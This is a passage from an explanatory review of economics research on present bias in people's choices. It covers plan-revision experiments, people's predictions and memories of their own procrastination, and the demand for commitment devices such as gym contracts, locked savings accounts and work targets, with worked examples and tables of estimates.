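For the Berkeley data, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they exclude the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. This range still includes 1. The published estimate of 0.888 is less precise than it looks, because its standard error accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about what students learned between their two choices.

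### How plausible are the shocks?

If a stable β caused the revisions, the same people should revise their plans by similar amounts each time. Sadoff and colleagues found that customers' tendency to switch to unhealthier foods on one occasion had a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.33 with their tendency to do so on another. Squaring these figures, Strack and Taubinsky infer that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. For the Berkeley students, they put the share at 2 per cent or less. Carelessness could explain much of the rest, but changes in taste and circumstances probably matter too.

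However, consistent people would produce the observed reversals only if these changes were also lopsided in the right direction. Of the 99 Amsterdam employees who ordered fruit, about 70 switched. If all 99 had the same prospects when they ordered, those who still wanted fruit on the day must have preferred it, on average, at least 2.4 times as strongly as the others preferred an unhealthy snack. Such a strong preference is possible, but ordinary fullness does not seem to create it, because only about a quarter of the people visited just after lunch took fruit.

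To explain the results without present bias, the shocks must also favour different things in different experiments. With snacks, the rare but strong reasons must be reasons to eat fruit, and with work, the news must usually make next week look easier relative to today. A β below 1 predicts the direction of both shifts without any assumption about shocks. Strack and Taubinsky themselves think it is unlikely to be a coincidence that most revision experiments find shifts towards immediate gratification. Their results are therefore a stronger objection to precise estimates of β than to the claim that present bias exists.

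People may also misjudge their future tastes. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of consistency requires correct expectations, so people who wrongly expect to want fruit next week count as inconsistent even if their β is 1. Even a reversal that was certain to happen would therefore not prove present bias.

### What commitment adds

Augenblick and colleagues argued that people whose tastes may change should want to keep their options open. The link they found between postponing work and choosing commitment is therefore evidence that random shocks are not the whole explanation. The grocery experiment offers weaker evidence. Customers who had exchanged foods were less likely to commit, as Sadoff and colleagues would expect of people who are unaware of their bias. But consistent people whose tastes often change would also be less likely to commit, because they have the most use for an exchange.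 Customers who had exchanged nothing lost little by committing. The best evidence against changing tastes as the explanation is that 59 per cent of the Los Angeles customers who had exchanged something at the first delivery later gave up a free option to do so again. They were told that neither answer would cause any trouble, although some may still have thought that committing was polite or responsible.

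Strack and Taubinsky conclude that commitment choices can narrow the range of possible values of β but cannot determine its exact value. Studying only people who accept commitment does not avoid the problem of changing tastes, because they also learn things between the two dates. Some people accept commitment by mistake, and some who know they are present-biased refuse it because they need the flexibility.

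### Food compared with money

In the pooled estimates, present bias is stronger for rewards such as food than for money. The explanations given in earlier sections were that people can borrow and save money, and that they spend it only after a delay. Strack and Taubinsky suggest that the gap may also arise because the value of money changes less from week to week than the appeal of a particular food or task. If so, some of the extra reversals with food would reflect changing tastes rather than a lower β.

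This can be only part of the explanation. People's need for cash also changes, as the experiments in Nigeria and Malawi showed, and food does not always produce the lower estimate. In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, the answers people were sure of showed less present bias for food-delivery vouchers than for hypothetical money, though the vouchers were valid for a whole week and so were not strictly immediate.

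Another approach is to test whether a separate measure of present bias predicts what people eat. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn asked participants two questions with real rewards to measure how much they favoured the present, and compared the answers with their grocery purchases and consumption in a field experiment. The measure strongly predicted food choices, including several patterns that suggest poor self-control. Purely random changes in appetite would not produce this link, so it is evidence that stable differences between people matter. However, it does not give an estimate of β for food.

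### Putting a price on the snack

Neither food experiment measured how strongly people preferred one food to another both in advance and on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that a researcher can solve the problem of changing tastes by measuring the strength of these preferences in units of something whose expected value stays the same between the two choices.

They imagine repeating the snack experiment with prices. A week ahead, and again on the day, each person states the most they would give up to get the snack they prefer, and the sum comes out of a payment due at some later date. Suppose someone would give up $1 in advance to have fruit. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for fruit with probability 0.2. The average value of fruit over the unhealthy snack is then

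0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20.

A consistent person with correct expectations would have offered $0.20 in advance, because the advance price should equal the average of the later prices. The offer of $1 shows that the unhealthy snack gains value as it becomes immediate. Rare, strong preferences no longer distort the comparison, because the average includes them at full strength.

The same method can estimate β for work. Suppose a person will be paid for a task well after doing it. In advance, β applies to both the effort and the pay, so it cancels out, and they ask for just enough to cover the discomfort they expect. On the day, β applies only to the pay, so they ask for 1/β times as much on average. Someone with a β of 0.9 who would ask for $9 in advance would ask for an average of $10 on the day. They would ask for more on a bad day and less on a good one, but these differences cancel out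 in the average if their expectations were correct.

This works only if nothing the person learns between the two choices changes how much they expect to value the later money. This is likely for small sums paid much later, and a researcher can also treat each extra dollar of a small sum as equally valuable. Large sums are riskier. Someone who loses their job between the two choices may expect to need the money more, and will then do the same work for less pay even if their β has not changed.

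Value can be measured in something other than money. In the example with work, the second period could be a year away instead of a week. A person learns little from a tiring Wednesday about how unpleasant an hour's work will be next year, so a change in how they divide the job would mostly reflect β and how they feel that day. Experiments that offer various wages for work, with the pay arriving later, come close to meeting the condition, and some also ask participants to predict their choices.

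## Do people foresee their own present bias? Predictions of future work

Researchers can estimate both β and perceived beta, β̂, by asking people to predict their later choices as well as make them. Predicting behavior with the model requires both parameters, because naive and sophisticated people with the same β can act very differently.

Some researchers have used surveys instead. Cerrone and colleagues describe one that compared people's ideal weight with the weight they expected to have in a year and the weight they actually reached. The answers are ambiguous because someone who expects to miss their ideal weight may not care much about it. The answers also don't provide a value for β̂.

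### Present bias as a pay cut

Suppose a person chooses how many tasks, e, to do on a certain day for a wage of w per task, and the pay arrives n days after the work. Write c′(e) for the extra discomfort of one more task and φ for the utility of one more unit of money. The person's answers then satisfy these first-order conditions:

- **Choice made in advance:** c′(e) = δⁿφw
- **Choice made on the day:** c′(e) = βδⁿφw
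- **Prediction of the choice on the day:** c′(e) = β̂δⁿφw

As in the earlier example of a task paid for later, β cancels out of the choice made in advance, but on the day of the work it reduces the value of the later pay. The person predicts their choice on that day by working out what they would do with the β they expect to have.

The conditions differ only in the factor that multiplies the wage, so present bias has the same effect as a pay cut. Suppose someone choosing in advance would do 40 tasks at 20 cents each, 38 at 19 cents and 32 at 16 cents. On the day, they do 32 tasks at 20 cents, as if the wage were 16 cents, so their β is 16/20, or 0.8. If they had predicted 38 tasks, their β̂ would be 19/20, or 0.95, and they would have foreseen a quarter of their bias. A researcher who offered only one wage would see tasks fall from 40 to 32 but would not know what pay cut would have the same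 effect.

Strack and Taubinsky pointed out that measuring work in units of later pay also avoids much of the problem of changing tastes if people know, on average, how busy or tired they will be.

### Naive about oneself but not about others

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) introduced the method in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on several future dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. The estimated β was 0.83, which means that immediacy reduced the number of tasks they chose about as much as a 17 per cent pay cut would have.

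Participants foresaw little of their present bias. According to Cerrone and colleagues, Augenblick and Rabin's estimates of β ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 across statistical models, while their estimates of β̂ were 1.00 to 1.01, never significantly different from 1. Augenblick and Rabin also reported estimates that allow for some foresight, concluding that participants understood no more than 24 per cent of their present bias, which would put β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. Another abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* gives a range of 9 to 18 per cent, based on estimates for individuals.

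The size of the reward for accurate predictions does not seem to have distorted these results. Augenblick and Rabin varied it at random between $0.25 and $8.25, and Cerrone and colleagues report that it affected neither predictions nor later choices. A large reward could have made sophisticated people look naive by leading them to predict more work than they expected to do, so that the prospect of losing the reward would push them to do it.

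People's answers also depended on how they felt at the time. Participants who had just finished some tasks wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks than those who had not yet started. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, the tendency of people to assume they will feel in the future much as they do now. The hungry office workers in Amsterdam also seemed to show this bias.

Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, asked whether people overlook present bias in general or only in themselves. An earlier draft (Fedyk, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. Participants from a Harvard subject pool logged in once a week for four weeks. In each one-minute round, characters appeared one at a time on a screen, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw an asterisk. They chose how many rounds to do, from 0 to 70, at wages of $0.10 to $0.30 a round. They had to start work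 as soon as the computer had selected one of their choices, with no more than 15 minutes of breaks, whereas the Berkeley students could choose in the morning and work at night.

Of the 278 people who completed the first session, 198 finished the experiment. On average they wanted to do 30.0 rounds when choosing in advance, but 26.5 when choosing on the day. Some participants predicted their own later choices, some predicted the others' average choices, and some did both, which gave 138 people in each analysis. Those who predicted their own choices expected to cut their work by only about half a round, which was not significantly different from zero. Those who predicted others' choices expected a fall from 28.3 rounds to 27.0. Including people who dropped out did not change this pattern.

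In the published version, Fedyk estimated that participants had a β of 0.82 but believed their own to be 1.03 and other people's to be 0.87. By these estimates, participants foresaw about 70 per cent of other people's bias. The draft's figures imply a smaller share, since participants expected others to cut their work by less than half as much as they actually did. In both versions, participants foresaw more bias in others than in themselves.

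This comparison makes some other explanations less likely. If participants had been too confused by the idea that a choice could change, they should have failed to predict such changes in others too. Cerrone and colleagues point out that Fedyk's participants predicted their later choices right after making their advance choices, and may have copied the earlier numbers. But participants who made predictions about others also saw the two questions side by side, and they answered them differently.

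Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco on the first day of a course. They had to choose a company to analyse and email its name to the instructor by 2 April. On average, they expected to do this 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to do it nine days before. The actual average was seven days before, so their predictions were much more accurate for their classmates than for themselves. The survey does not measure β, and some students may have sent the email later than they predicted because the term was busier than they expected.

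### Separate biases for effort and pay

Augenblick and Rabin, like Fedyk, assumed that effort and pay share the same β and the same β̂. Participants in both studies always received their pay after all the work was over, so the researchers could not estimate separate values from their choices. Cerrone and colleagues relaxed this assumption in their three-day typing experiment by having participants make some choices on the day of payment.

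Let βₑ be the factor on future effort and βₘ the factor on future money. If we ignore δ, the table shows the wage at which an unbiased person would make the same choice.

| Choice | Work | Pay | Equivalent wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Day 1 or 2, about the same day | Immediate | Future | βₘw |
| On Day 1 or 2, about a later day | Future | Future | (βₘ/βₑ)w |
| On Day 3, about the same day | Immediate | Immediate | w |

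Comparing same-day choices with choices about a later day gives βₑ, while comparing same-day choices on Day 3 with those on earlier days gives βₘ. The corresponding parameters for predictions are β̂ₑ and β̂ₘ. On Day 1, participants predicted what they would choose on Day 2 for that day and for Day 3. On Day 2, they predicted what they would choose on Day 3.

Cerrone and colleagues recruited 138 people, of whom 108 answered every question. They excluded seven who never varied their answers, then 21 who most often gave answers that conflicted with the model, such as choosing less work at a higher wage. The remaining 80 produced these estimates:

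| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Estimate if δ = 1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βₑ (effort) | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| β̂ₑ (effort, perceived) | 0.80 | 0.53 to 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.13 |
| βₘ (money) | 0.95 | 0.64 to 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.30 |
| β̂ₘ (money, perceived) | 0.95 | 0.66 to 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.79 to 1.29 |

Only βₑ is significantly below 1. The estimates of β̂ₑ suggest partial naivety, but their confidence intervals include 1, so participants could have been completely naive. They could also have been fully sophisticated, because β̂ₑ does not differ significantly from βₑ.

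A simpler regression, which makes no assumption about the shape of the cost of effort, gives better evidence of foresight. Participants predicted they would choose 3.09 fewer tasks for the same day than for a later day, about three-quarters of the actual difference of 4.17. The predicted difference was significantly above zero (p < 0.05) but not significantly different from the actual one. The evidence is not strong, because a direct comparison of the predictions for Day 2 and Day 3 found no significant difference.

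One reason for the imprecision is that few of the predictions contain information about β̂ₑ. For example, when participants predicted their Day 3 choice about Day 3 work, the work and the pay would both be immediate, so neither perceived bias should have affected the answer. The reward for accuracy also gave participants little reason to think about present bias. They could earn 20 pence if a randomly selected prediction was within two jobs of their actual choice, and 87 per cent of predictions were that close. The average effect of present bias was only about half a job, so someone who ignored it would usually still have earned the reward.

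Estimates for individuals suggest that people have some awareness of their own bias. For effort, 59 of 77 participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias, including 20 who were future-biased. If predictions had been unrelated to behavior, about 40 would have been correct. The correlation between βₑ and β̂ₑ was 0.77, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 between β and β̂ in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment.

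### Why the experiments disagree

| | β | β̂ | Time between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81 to 0.84 | 1.00 to 1.01 | One week |
| Fedyk | 0.82 to 0.86 | 1.03 to 1.05 | One week |
| Cerrone and colleagues, effort | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | One day |

When Cerrone and colleagues assumed a shared β in their own data, they estimated β at 0.71 and β̂ at 0.74, which made participants look almost fully sophisticated. The assumption therefore does not explain why Augenblick and Rabin, and Fedyk, found so little foresight. The model with a shared β also fitted significantly worse than the one with separate parameters (p < 0.01).

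Augenblick and Rabin compared people's plans for later work with their predictions about same-day work. The equivalent wages are (βₘ/βₑ)w and β̂ₘw, respectively, so the ratio of the prediction's wage to the plan's is β̂ₘβₑ/βₘ. If actual and predicted biases are the same for money and effort, this ratio is β̂. But if people have no bias about money and know it, the ratio is βₑ, and they look fully sophisticated whatever they believe about their bias over effort. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio near 1. People with a βₑ of 0.83 would produce that ratio only if they overestimated the weight they will later give to future pay, and participants in the three-day experiment showed no sign of doing so.

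The time between sessions is a more likely explanation. People usually know whether they will be busy tomorrow, but not a week from now. Cerrone and colleagues acknowledge that a one-day gap may make predictions more accurate and so raise estimated sophistication. If so, participants in the three-day experiment may have known more about their schedules but no more about their β.

The exclusions might also have affected the results. One criterion was how often a participant assigned less work to a later day than to an earlier one, as a future-biased person would. Removing such people could lower the average βₑ, and β̂ₑ too if they foresaw their future bias. However, the results were very similar when Cerrone and colleagues removed only the worst 5 per cent on each criterion instead of the worst 10.

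Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers calculate foresight. Participants in the three-day experiment foresaw between 57 and 67 per cent of their bias over effort, according to the group estimates. But when Cerrone and colleagues used Augenblick and Rabin's method for comparing individuals, they found only about 26 per cent, close to Augenblick and Rabin's upper figure of 24 per cent. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the gap between the experiments may be smaller than their main estimates suggest.

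### Present bias or optimism about free time?

Someone who is too optimistic about their free time can make the same predictions and choices as a naive person with present bias. Suppose a person with a β of 1 always expects next week to be quieter than it turns out to be. They plan to do 30 rounds of work next week and predict that they will still want to do 30 when the day comes. The week is as busy as usual, so they choose 26. A researcher who assumed that the person had correctly expected how busy the week would be would estimate a β below 1 and a β̂ of 1.

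This explanation is hard to dismiss. The published abstract of *Asymmetric Naïveté* reports that participants who underestimated their own bias relative to other people's also tended to be too optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, again compared with others.

Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tried to separate the two explanations by telling people about their own past behavior. On the first morning of a two-week experiment, participants divided a set of tasks between later that day and two days afterwards. They could also commit to this division by accepting extra tasks. That evening, those who had not committed could change the division. A week later, a randomly chosen group saw how much work they had postponed and how accurately they had predicted their bedtimes. Everyone then repeated the task decisions.

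This information should affect the two kinds of people differently. An optimist learns that they have less free time than they thought, so they make a more realistic plan and postpone less of it. A naive present-biased person learns that their β is lower than they thought. They still prefer the same division of work in advance, but now they have a reason to commit to it.

Breig and colleagues found that, among people who had postponed work in the first week, those who received the information postponed significantly less in the second week than those who did not. They also became more willing to commit. Present bias alone would explain the increased demand for commitment but not the reduction in postponed work. People had also usually gone to bed later than they planned, and the information helped them predict their bedtimes, so it probably corrected some of their beliefs.

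The reduction may not have come entirely from more realistic beliefs. People who see a record of their own procrastination may feel embarrassed and try harder to keep to the next plan. Breig and colleagues presented the information neutrally to avoid this, and found no evidence that participants tried to please the experimenters. But people might also try harder for their own sake, which neither model includes.

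Breig and colleagues also classified each informed participant who had postponed work in the first week, by comparing them with a similar participant who had not received the information. Informed participants counted as optimistic if they reduced postponement by more than their match did, and as present-biased if their demand for commitment rose by more. Of these participants, 39 per cent were only optimistic, 25 per cent only present-biased, 21 per cent both and 15 per cent neither. These shares are weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, because random changes with no tied pairs would also have put about a quarter of the participants in each category.

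### Remembering past choices

The participants in this experiment could have learned the same lesson by remembering what they had done a week earlier. More generally, people who repeatedly abandon their plans should eventually stop being surprised. One possible reason they don't is that they misremember what they did.

Using data from a field experiment on gym attendance, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, found that people overestimated both how often they had gone to the gym and how often they would go. People were also more likely to remember visits than absences. In the paper's model, this kind of selective memory can keep people naive indefinitely, because lapses affect their beliefs less than successes do.

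An earlier version of the paper by Sial and colleagues reports that people who overestimated their past gym attendance more also overestimated their future attendance more. They were willing to pay less for an incentive to go more often, and they predicted attendance closer to their own goals. This is what we would expect if faulty memories make people naive, but the data do not establish the direction of cause. People who think of themselves as regular gym-goers might use that belief to estimate both past and future visits.

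In *Remembering past present biases*, Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026) tested how well university students remembered their choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The students made these choices on two visits, with an immediate reward available only on the second. On a third visit, each student tried to recall their choices from one of the earlier visits, selected at random. Present-biased students recalled choices involving immediate rewards less accurately than time-consistent students did.

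Bakó and colleagues think that some students remembered their choices as more virtuous than they had been. Carelessness could also have contributed. A student who chooses without much thought is more likely both to contradict an earlier choice and to forget it, and the study did find that time-inconsistent students had less accurate memories. The direction of the errors does not distinguish between these explanations, because a student who took the earlier of two rewards and misremembers the choice can only remember it as more patient. However, Bakó and colleagues report that present-biased students showed a clearly different pattern from future-biased ones, which carelessness alone would not predict.

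These studies did not measure how well people remember unpleasant work that they planned and then cut back. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, registered an experiment to test this in March 2026, due to end in June 2027. They plan to recruit at least 125 people and extend Augenblick and Rabin's design by asking participants to recall their earlier choices as well as predict later ones. Participants who understand their past bias should recall choosing less work when it was immediate than when it was in the future. The researchers can then check whether those who forget this difference are also the ones who fail to foresee it.

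## Gym memberships, savings accounts and the demand for commitment

Asking people to predict their own behavior is one way to find out whether they foresee their present bias. Another is to offer them a commitment device and see who wants it. Four premises together imply that a person should:

1. They are present-biased (β is below 1).
2. They know this, at least in part (β̂ is also below 1).
3. The device would bring their later choice closer to what they want now.
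4. The improvement is worth more to them than the device costs, including any freedom they give up.

Someone with a β of 1 agrees with their later self, so penalizing or removing an option cannot improve their later choices. They should refuse any commitment device that has a cost and be indifferent to a free one, unless they want it for some other reason. Researchers often reason backwards from this and, as Zhang and Greiner (2020) note in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, usually call people who accept commitment sophisticated and people who refuse it naive.

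### Paying by the month at the gym

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could choose a monthly contract, which cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until they cancelled, or an annual contract for ten times the monthly fee. They could also pay $12 a visit or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

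Members who paid more than $70 a month went to the gym 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have saved money by paying for each visit, and the average unsubsidised member lost about $600 over a membership.

A sophisticated person might pay extra for a monthly gym contract as a commitment device. Suppose a visit takes effort worth $15 today and brings health benefits worth $30 later, and β is 0.7. Under a monthly contract another visit is free, so the person compares $15 with 0.7 × $30 = $21 and goes. With a ten-visit pass, each visit also uses up $10 that they will have to replace later. Discounted to $7, this raises the total cost to $22, which is more than $21, so they stay at home. In advance they want to go in both cases, because the $30 benefit exceeds even the pass's full cost of $25 per visit,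 including effort.

But a sophisticated person would also know how often they will go to the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier report that users predicted 9.50 visits a month, while actual visits averaged 4.17. Someone who went 9.50 times a month would pay $7 to $9 a visit under the monthly contract, so people could have chosen it simply because it looked cheap.

Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. Monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year, although they had paid extra for the right to cancel at any time. The monthly contract continued until the member cancelled it, whereas the annual one expired unless renewed.

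DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were overconfident, though not necessarily about self-control. The main findings would be the same if members had a β of 1 but overestimated how efficiently they would fit exercise into their lives. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of these findings.

Present bias alone does not easily explain the late cancellations. Members could cancel with a written note, and those who did so before the 10th of the month owed nothing more. With a β of 0.7 and a monthly fee of $70, a naive person would let that deadline pass only if writing the note was at least as unpleasant as losing about $163. Members more likely forgot, or expected to start going again.

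### Locked savings accounts

A gym contract provides exercise as well as commitment. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported an experiment with a savings account that offered little besides commitment. A bank in the Philippines invited randomly chosen clients to open the account, which barred withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had set.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports that 28 per cent of clients offered the account accepted it and that it raised savings by 81 per cent on average. Ashraf and colleagues had also asked clients to choose between hypothetical payments. Women whose choices showed more impatience about near dates than distant ones were more likely to open an account. The model predicts this if some of these women knew about their bias.

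However, a person with a β of 1 might also want a locked account, to protect money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for loans. Most clients made little use of the account, which the average does not show. Half made no deposit after the opening one, and of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

### Contracts that can only lower pay

In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) studied commitment among people doing their ordinary jobs, in a year-long experiment at an Indian data-entry firm. The experiment involved 102 employees, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. Employees normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately. Under the alternative contract, they earned the same rate if they met a daily target and half that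 rate if they fell short.

With a target of 5,000 fields, a worker who entered 5,000 would earn 150 rupees under either contract. A worker who entered 4,900 would earn 147 rupees under the normal contract and 73.50 under the one with the target. Economists call the target contract dominated because it never pays more and sometimes pays less. The researchers had the firm impose targets on some workers, and at other times let workers choose whether to set one.

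Workers chose dominated contracts 36 per cent of the time, according to the working-paper version by Kaur and colleagues. Using these contracts raised output as much as an 18 per cent increase in the piece rate would have. The rise in output is better evidence of present bias than acceptance alone, because it shows that the contracts changed behavior in the way a present-biased worker would want.

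The experiment also measured impatience separately. J-PAL explains that the researchers randomly assigned workers a weekly payday of Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. Workers entered more data as their payday approached. Kaur and colleagues found that the workers who responded most to payday also tended to respond most to the contracts, and that this correlation grew with experience. If workers had chosen the contracts by mistake, the correlation should have weakened with experience.

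The payday effect fits the beta-delta model only roughly. If the present lasts a day or less, β reduces the value of pay by the same factor on every day before payday, so the model predicts a jump in effort on payday itself. A gradual rise earlier in the week would fit hyperbolic discounting better. Payday should also matter little to workers who can borrow or draw on savings, so the effect suggests that the workers studied either had little access to other money or cared about receiving their pay for its own sake.

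### Penalties that are too small

John tested a stronger savings commitment with 913 people in low-income areas near two bank branches in the Philippines. Everyone made a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and received an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. John then offered a randomly chosen half an account that required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Clients chose their own penalty for defaulting, which went to charity. A quarter of the sample was offered the locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had studied, and the rest received no further offer.

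| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Effect of the offer on average bank savings | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Clients who did not follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% made no further deposit |

The averages in the second row include people who refused the offer. The instalment account had a large effect, since people who received neither offer saved an average of only 27 pesos by their goal date. But most people who opened one defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

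John thinks many of the savers who defaulted had chosen a penalty too small to work. Suppose paying an instalment takes away 100 units of utility today and brings 120 later. With a β of 0.7, the future benefit counts for only 84, so the person will pay only if the penalty for defaulting exceeds 16. If they believe their β is 0.8 (β̂ = 0.8), they expect the benefit to count for 96 and think a penalty of 5 will be enough. They sign the contract, default, and lose the 5. A fully naive person sees no need for a penalty. A sophisticated person knows that the penalty must exceed 16, and may refuse the contract because illness or a bad week at work could force them to pay it.

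Most clients either stopped depositing immediately after opening the account or completed the plan. Bad luck could also cause defaults, but those defaults would probably occur at different points in the plan.

To measure sophistication, John combined people's time-inconsistent answers to questions about money with their own reports of how tempted they felt. Present bias by itself predicted who defaulted on an instalment account but not who opened one. Among people with the same level of inconsistency, the more sophisticated were less likely to open an account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. This is the pattern the example implies. However, reported temptation is only a rough proxy for β̂, and people who report more temptation may differ in other ways.

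Other commitments have the same problem. John compiled acceptance and completion rates from several field studies. Some of these rates appear here alongside John's own result.

| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits, with a chosen penalty | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed |
| Money staked on never going 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% succeeded |
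| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Daily pay that depends on a test for alcohol | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% passed |

Failing to complete a contract does not prove that signing it was a mistake. A smoker with a one-in-three chance of quitting might reasonably risk some savings on the attempt. In the nicotine experiment, the offer of a contract raised the chance of quitting by three percentage points among everyone who received it, while contract holders who failed the test lost an average of 277 pesos. John notes that people may also benefit from trying. But most clients with the instalment account stopped almost as soon as they started, which makes it hard to believe that they had judged their chances correctly.

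### Contracts for fewer visits

Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer, Mark Stehr, Justin Sydnor and Dmitry Taubinsky studied why people accept commitment contracts. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between an unconditional payment and the same payment only if they visited the gym a minimum number of times over the following weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so it was useful only as a commitment. About a third to two-thirds of participants chose it, depending on the number of visits required, and the contracts increased attendance.

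Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if the participant made fewer than a certain number of gym visits. Present bias makes people exercise less than they planned, so it gives them no reason to want such a contract. About three in ten people accepted one. Of those who accepted a contract for more visits, about half also accepted one for fewer. A few people may exercise too much and want to stop, but that cannot explain why so many accepted both.

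Random errors can produce this pattern. Suppose both contracts would make everyone worse off by $1, but people misjudge the value of each by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of $5. About 42 per cent will then think that a given contract benefits them and accept it. Errors in the other direction do not offset this, because someone who thinks a contract is terrible can only refuse it. Some participants may also have agreed to whatever the researchers proposed. Errors by students who were nearly indifferent could explain much of the demand for free commitment at Berkeley, where few students wanted commitment once it cost $0.25.

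To measure present bias without relying on these contracts, Carrera and colleagues asked people how often they expected to go to the gym under various payments per visit, and how much they valued those payments. Suppose a visit costs c in effort today and brings a health benefit b and a payment p later. A person then

- wants in advance to go if b + p > c
- expects to go if β̂(b + p) > c
- actually goes if β(b + p) > c.

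The gap between expected and actual visits shows how far β is below β̂. The value people place on the payments helps to identify β̂. For example, a person might expect to go 10 times without payment and 12 times for $2 a visit. If their β̂ is 1, the offer is worth about 11 × $2 = $22 to them, because they expect to be almost indifferent about the two extra visits. If their β̂ is 0.8 and b is $10, they expect to skip visits that are worth making. Each of the two extra visits then adds about 0.2 × $11 = $2.20, so they value the offer at about $26.40. Random errors matter less here because people can err in either direction, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average.

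Carrera and colleagues estimated a β of 0.55 and a β̂ of 0.84, so participants foresaw about a third of their bias, more than Augenblick and Rabin found with laboratory tasks. But neither parameter was closely related to who accepted the commitment contracts.

Some participants received information meant to make them more aware of their bias. Zhang and Greiner point out that this reduced their demand for commitment, probably because it made them realise that they might miss the target and lose the money. John's more sophisticated savers similarly stayed away from the instalment account. Information increased demand for commitment in the experiment by Breig and colleagues, where people committed to a division of work over only two days. They could predict their circumstances more easily than someone planning several weeks of exercise.

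Carrera and colleagues calculate that their commitment contracts made participants worse off on average, and that a payment for each visit could have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently. Someone with a target of 12 visits who has made only four with a week to go will lose the whole sum, so the contract no longer gives them a reason to exercise. A payment per visit still would. Unlike the finding that people accepted contradictory contracts, these calculations depend on the estimated model.

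### Small gains from binding oneself

Zhang and Greiner used choices between dated gift cards to identify which of 87 people at an Australian university were time inconsistent, then offered all 87 a contract that fixed their later choice. Between 16 and 31 per cent of the inconsistent participants accepted the contract when it was free, and between 3 and 7 per cent did when it cost $2. Neither time inconsistency nor scores on a working memory test, used as a proxy for sophistication, predicted who accepted.

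The lack of a link between demand for commitment and time inconsistency is weak evidence against the beta-delta model. The gift cards always arrived at least a week after the relevant choice, so β would have reduced the value of both options by the same proportion and given nobody a reason to commit. When commitment came with a card that arrived three days sooner, both sophisticated and naive people should have accepted it, but only about half did. This suggests that people either misunderstood the contracts or disliked losing a choice.

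Commitment may be unpopular even among people who understand it. In David Laibson's calibrated model in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), the disadvantages of commitment often outweigh the benefits people perceive, and demand for it is "a special case rather than the general case". The reasons include uncertainty about the future, partial naivety and the direct cost of commitment.

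An example from lecture slides by Laibson (2018) helps to show how small the benefits can be. A person chooses an amount of effort, e, which causes discomfort of e²/2 now and brings a benefit of e later. In advance, β applies to both, so the person wants to maximise

e − e²/2,

and the best choice is e = 1, with a value of 0.5. On the day, the person maximises βe − e²/2 and chooses e = β. If β is 0.8, the value of this lower effort, judged in advance, is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. Committing to e = 1 therefore gains only 0.02, or 4 per cent.

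In general, the gain from commitment is (1 − β)²/2. Halving the bias, 1 − β, cuts the gain to a quarter, because the last bit of effort before the ideal amount adds little net benefit. A partially naive person expects an even smaller gain. With the parameters from the gym experiment, the gain would be 0.101, but the person would expect 0.013, about an eighth as much.

Now add uncertainty to the example. On half of all days, each unit of effort causes 0.3 more discomfort than usual, and on the other half it causes 0.3 less. The person learns which kind of day it is only when it arrives. With β at 0.8, the results are:

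| | Effort on a bad day | Effort on a good day | Average value, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal plan | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.545 |
| Free choice on the day | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.525 |
| Commitment to exactly 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Commitment to at least 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.535 |

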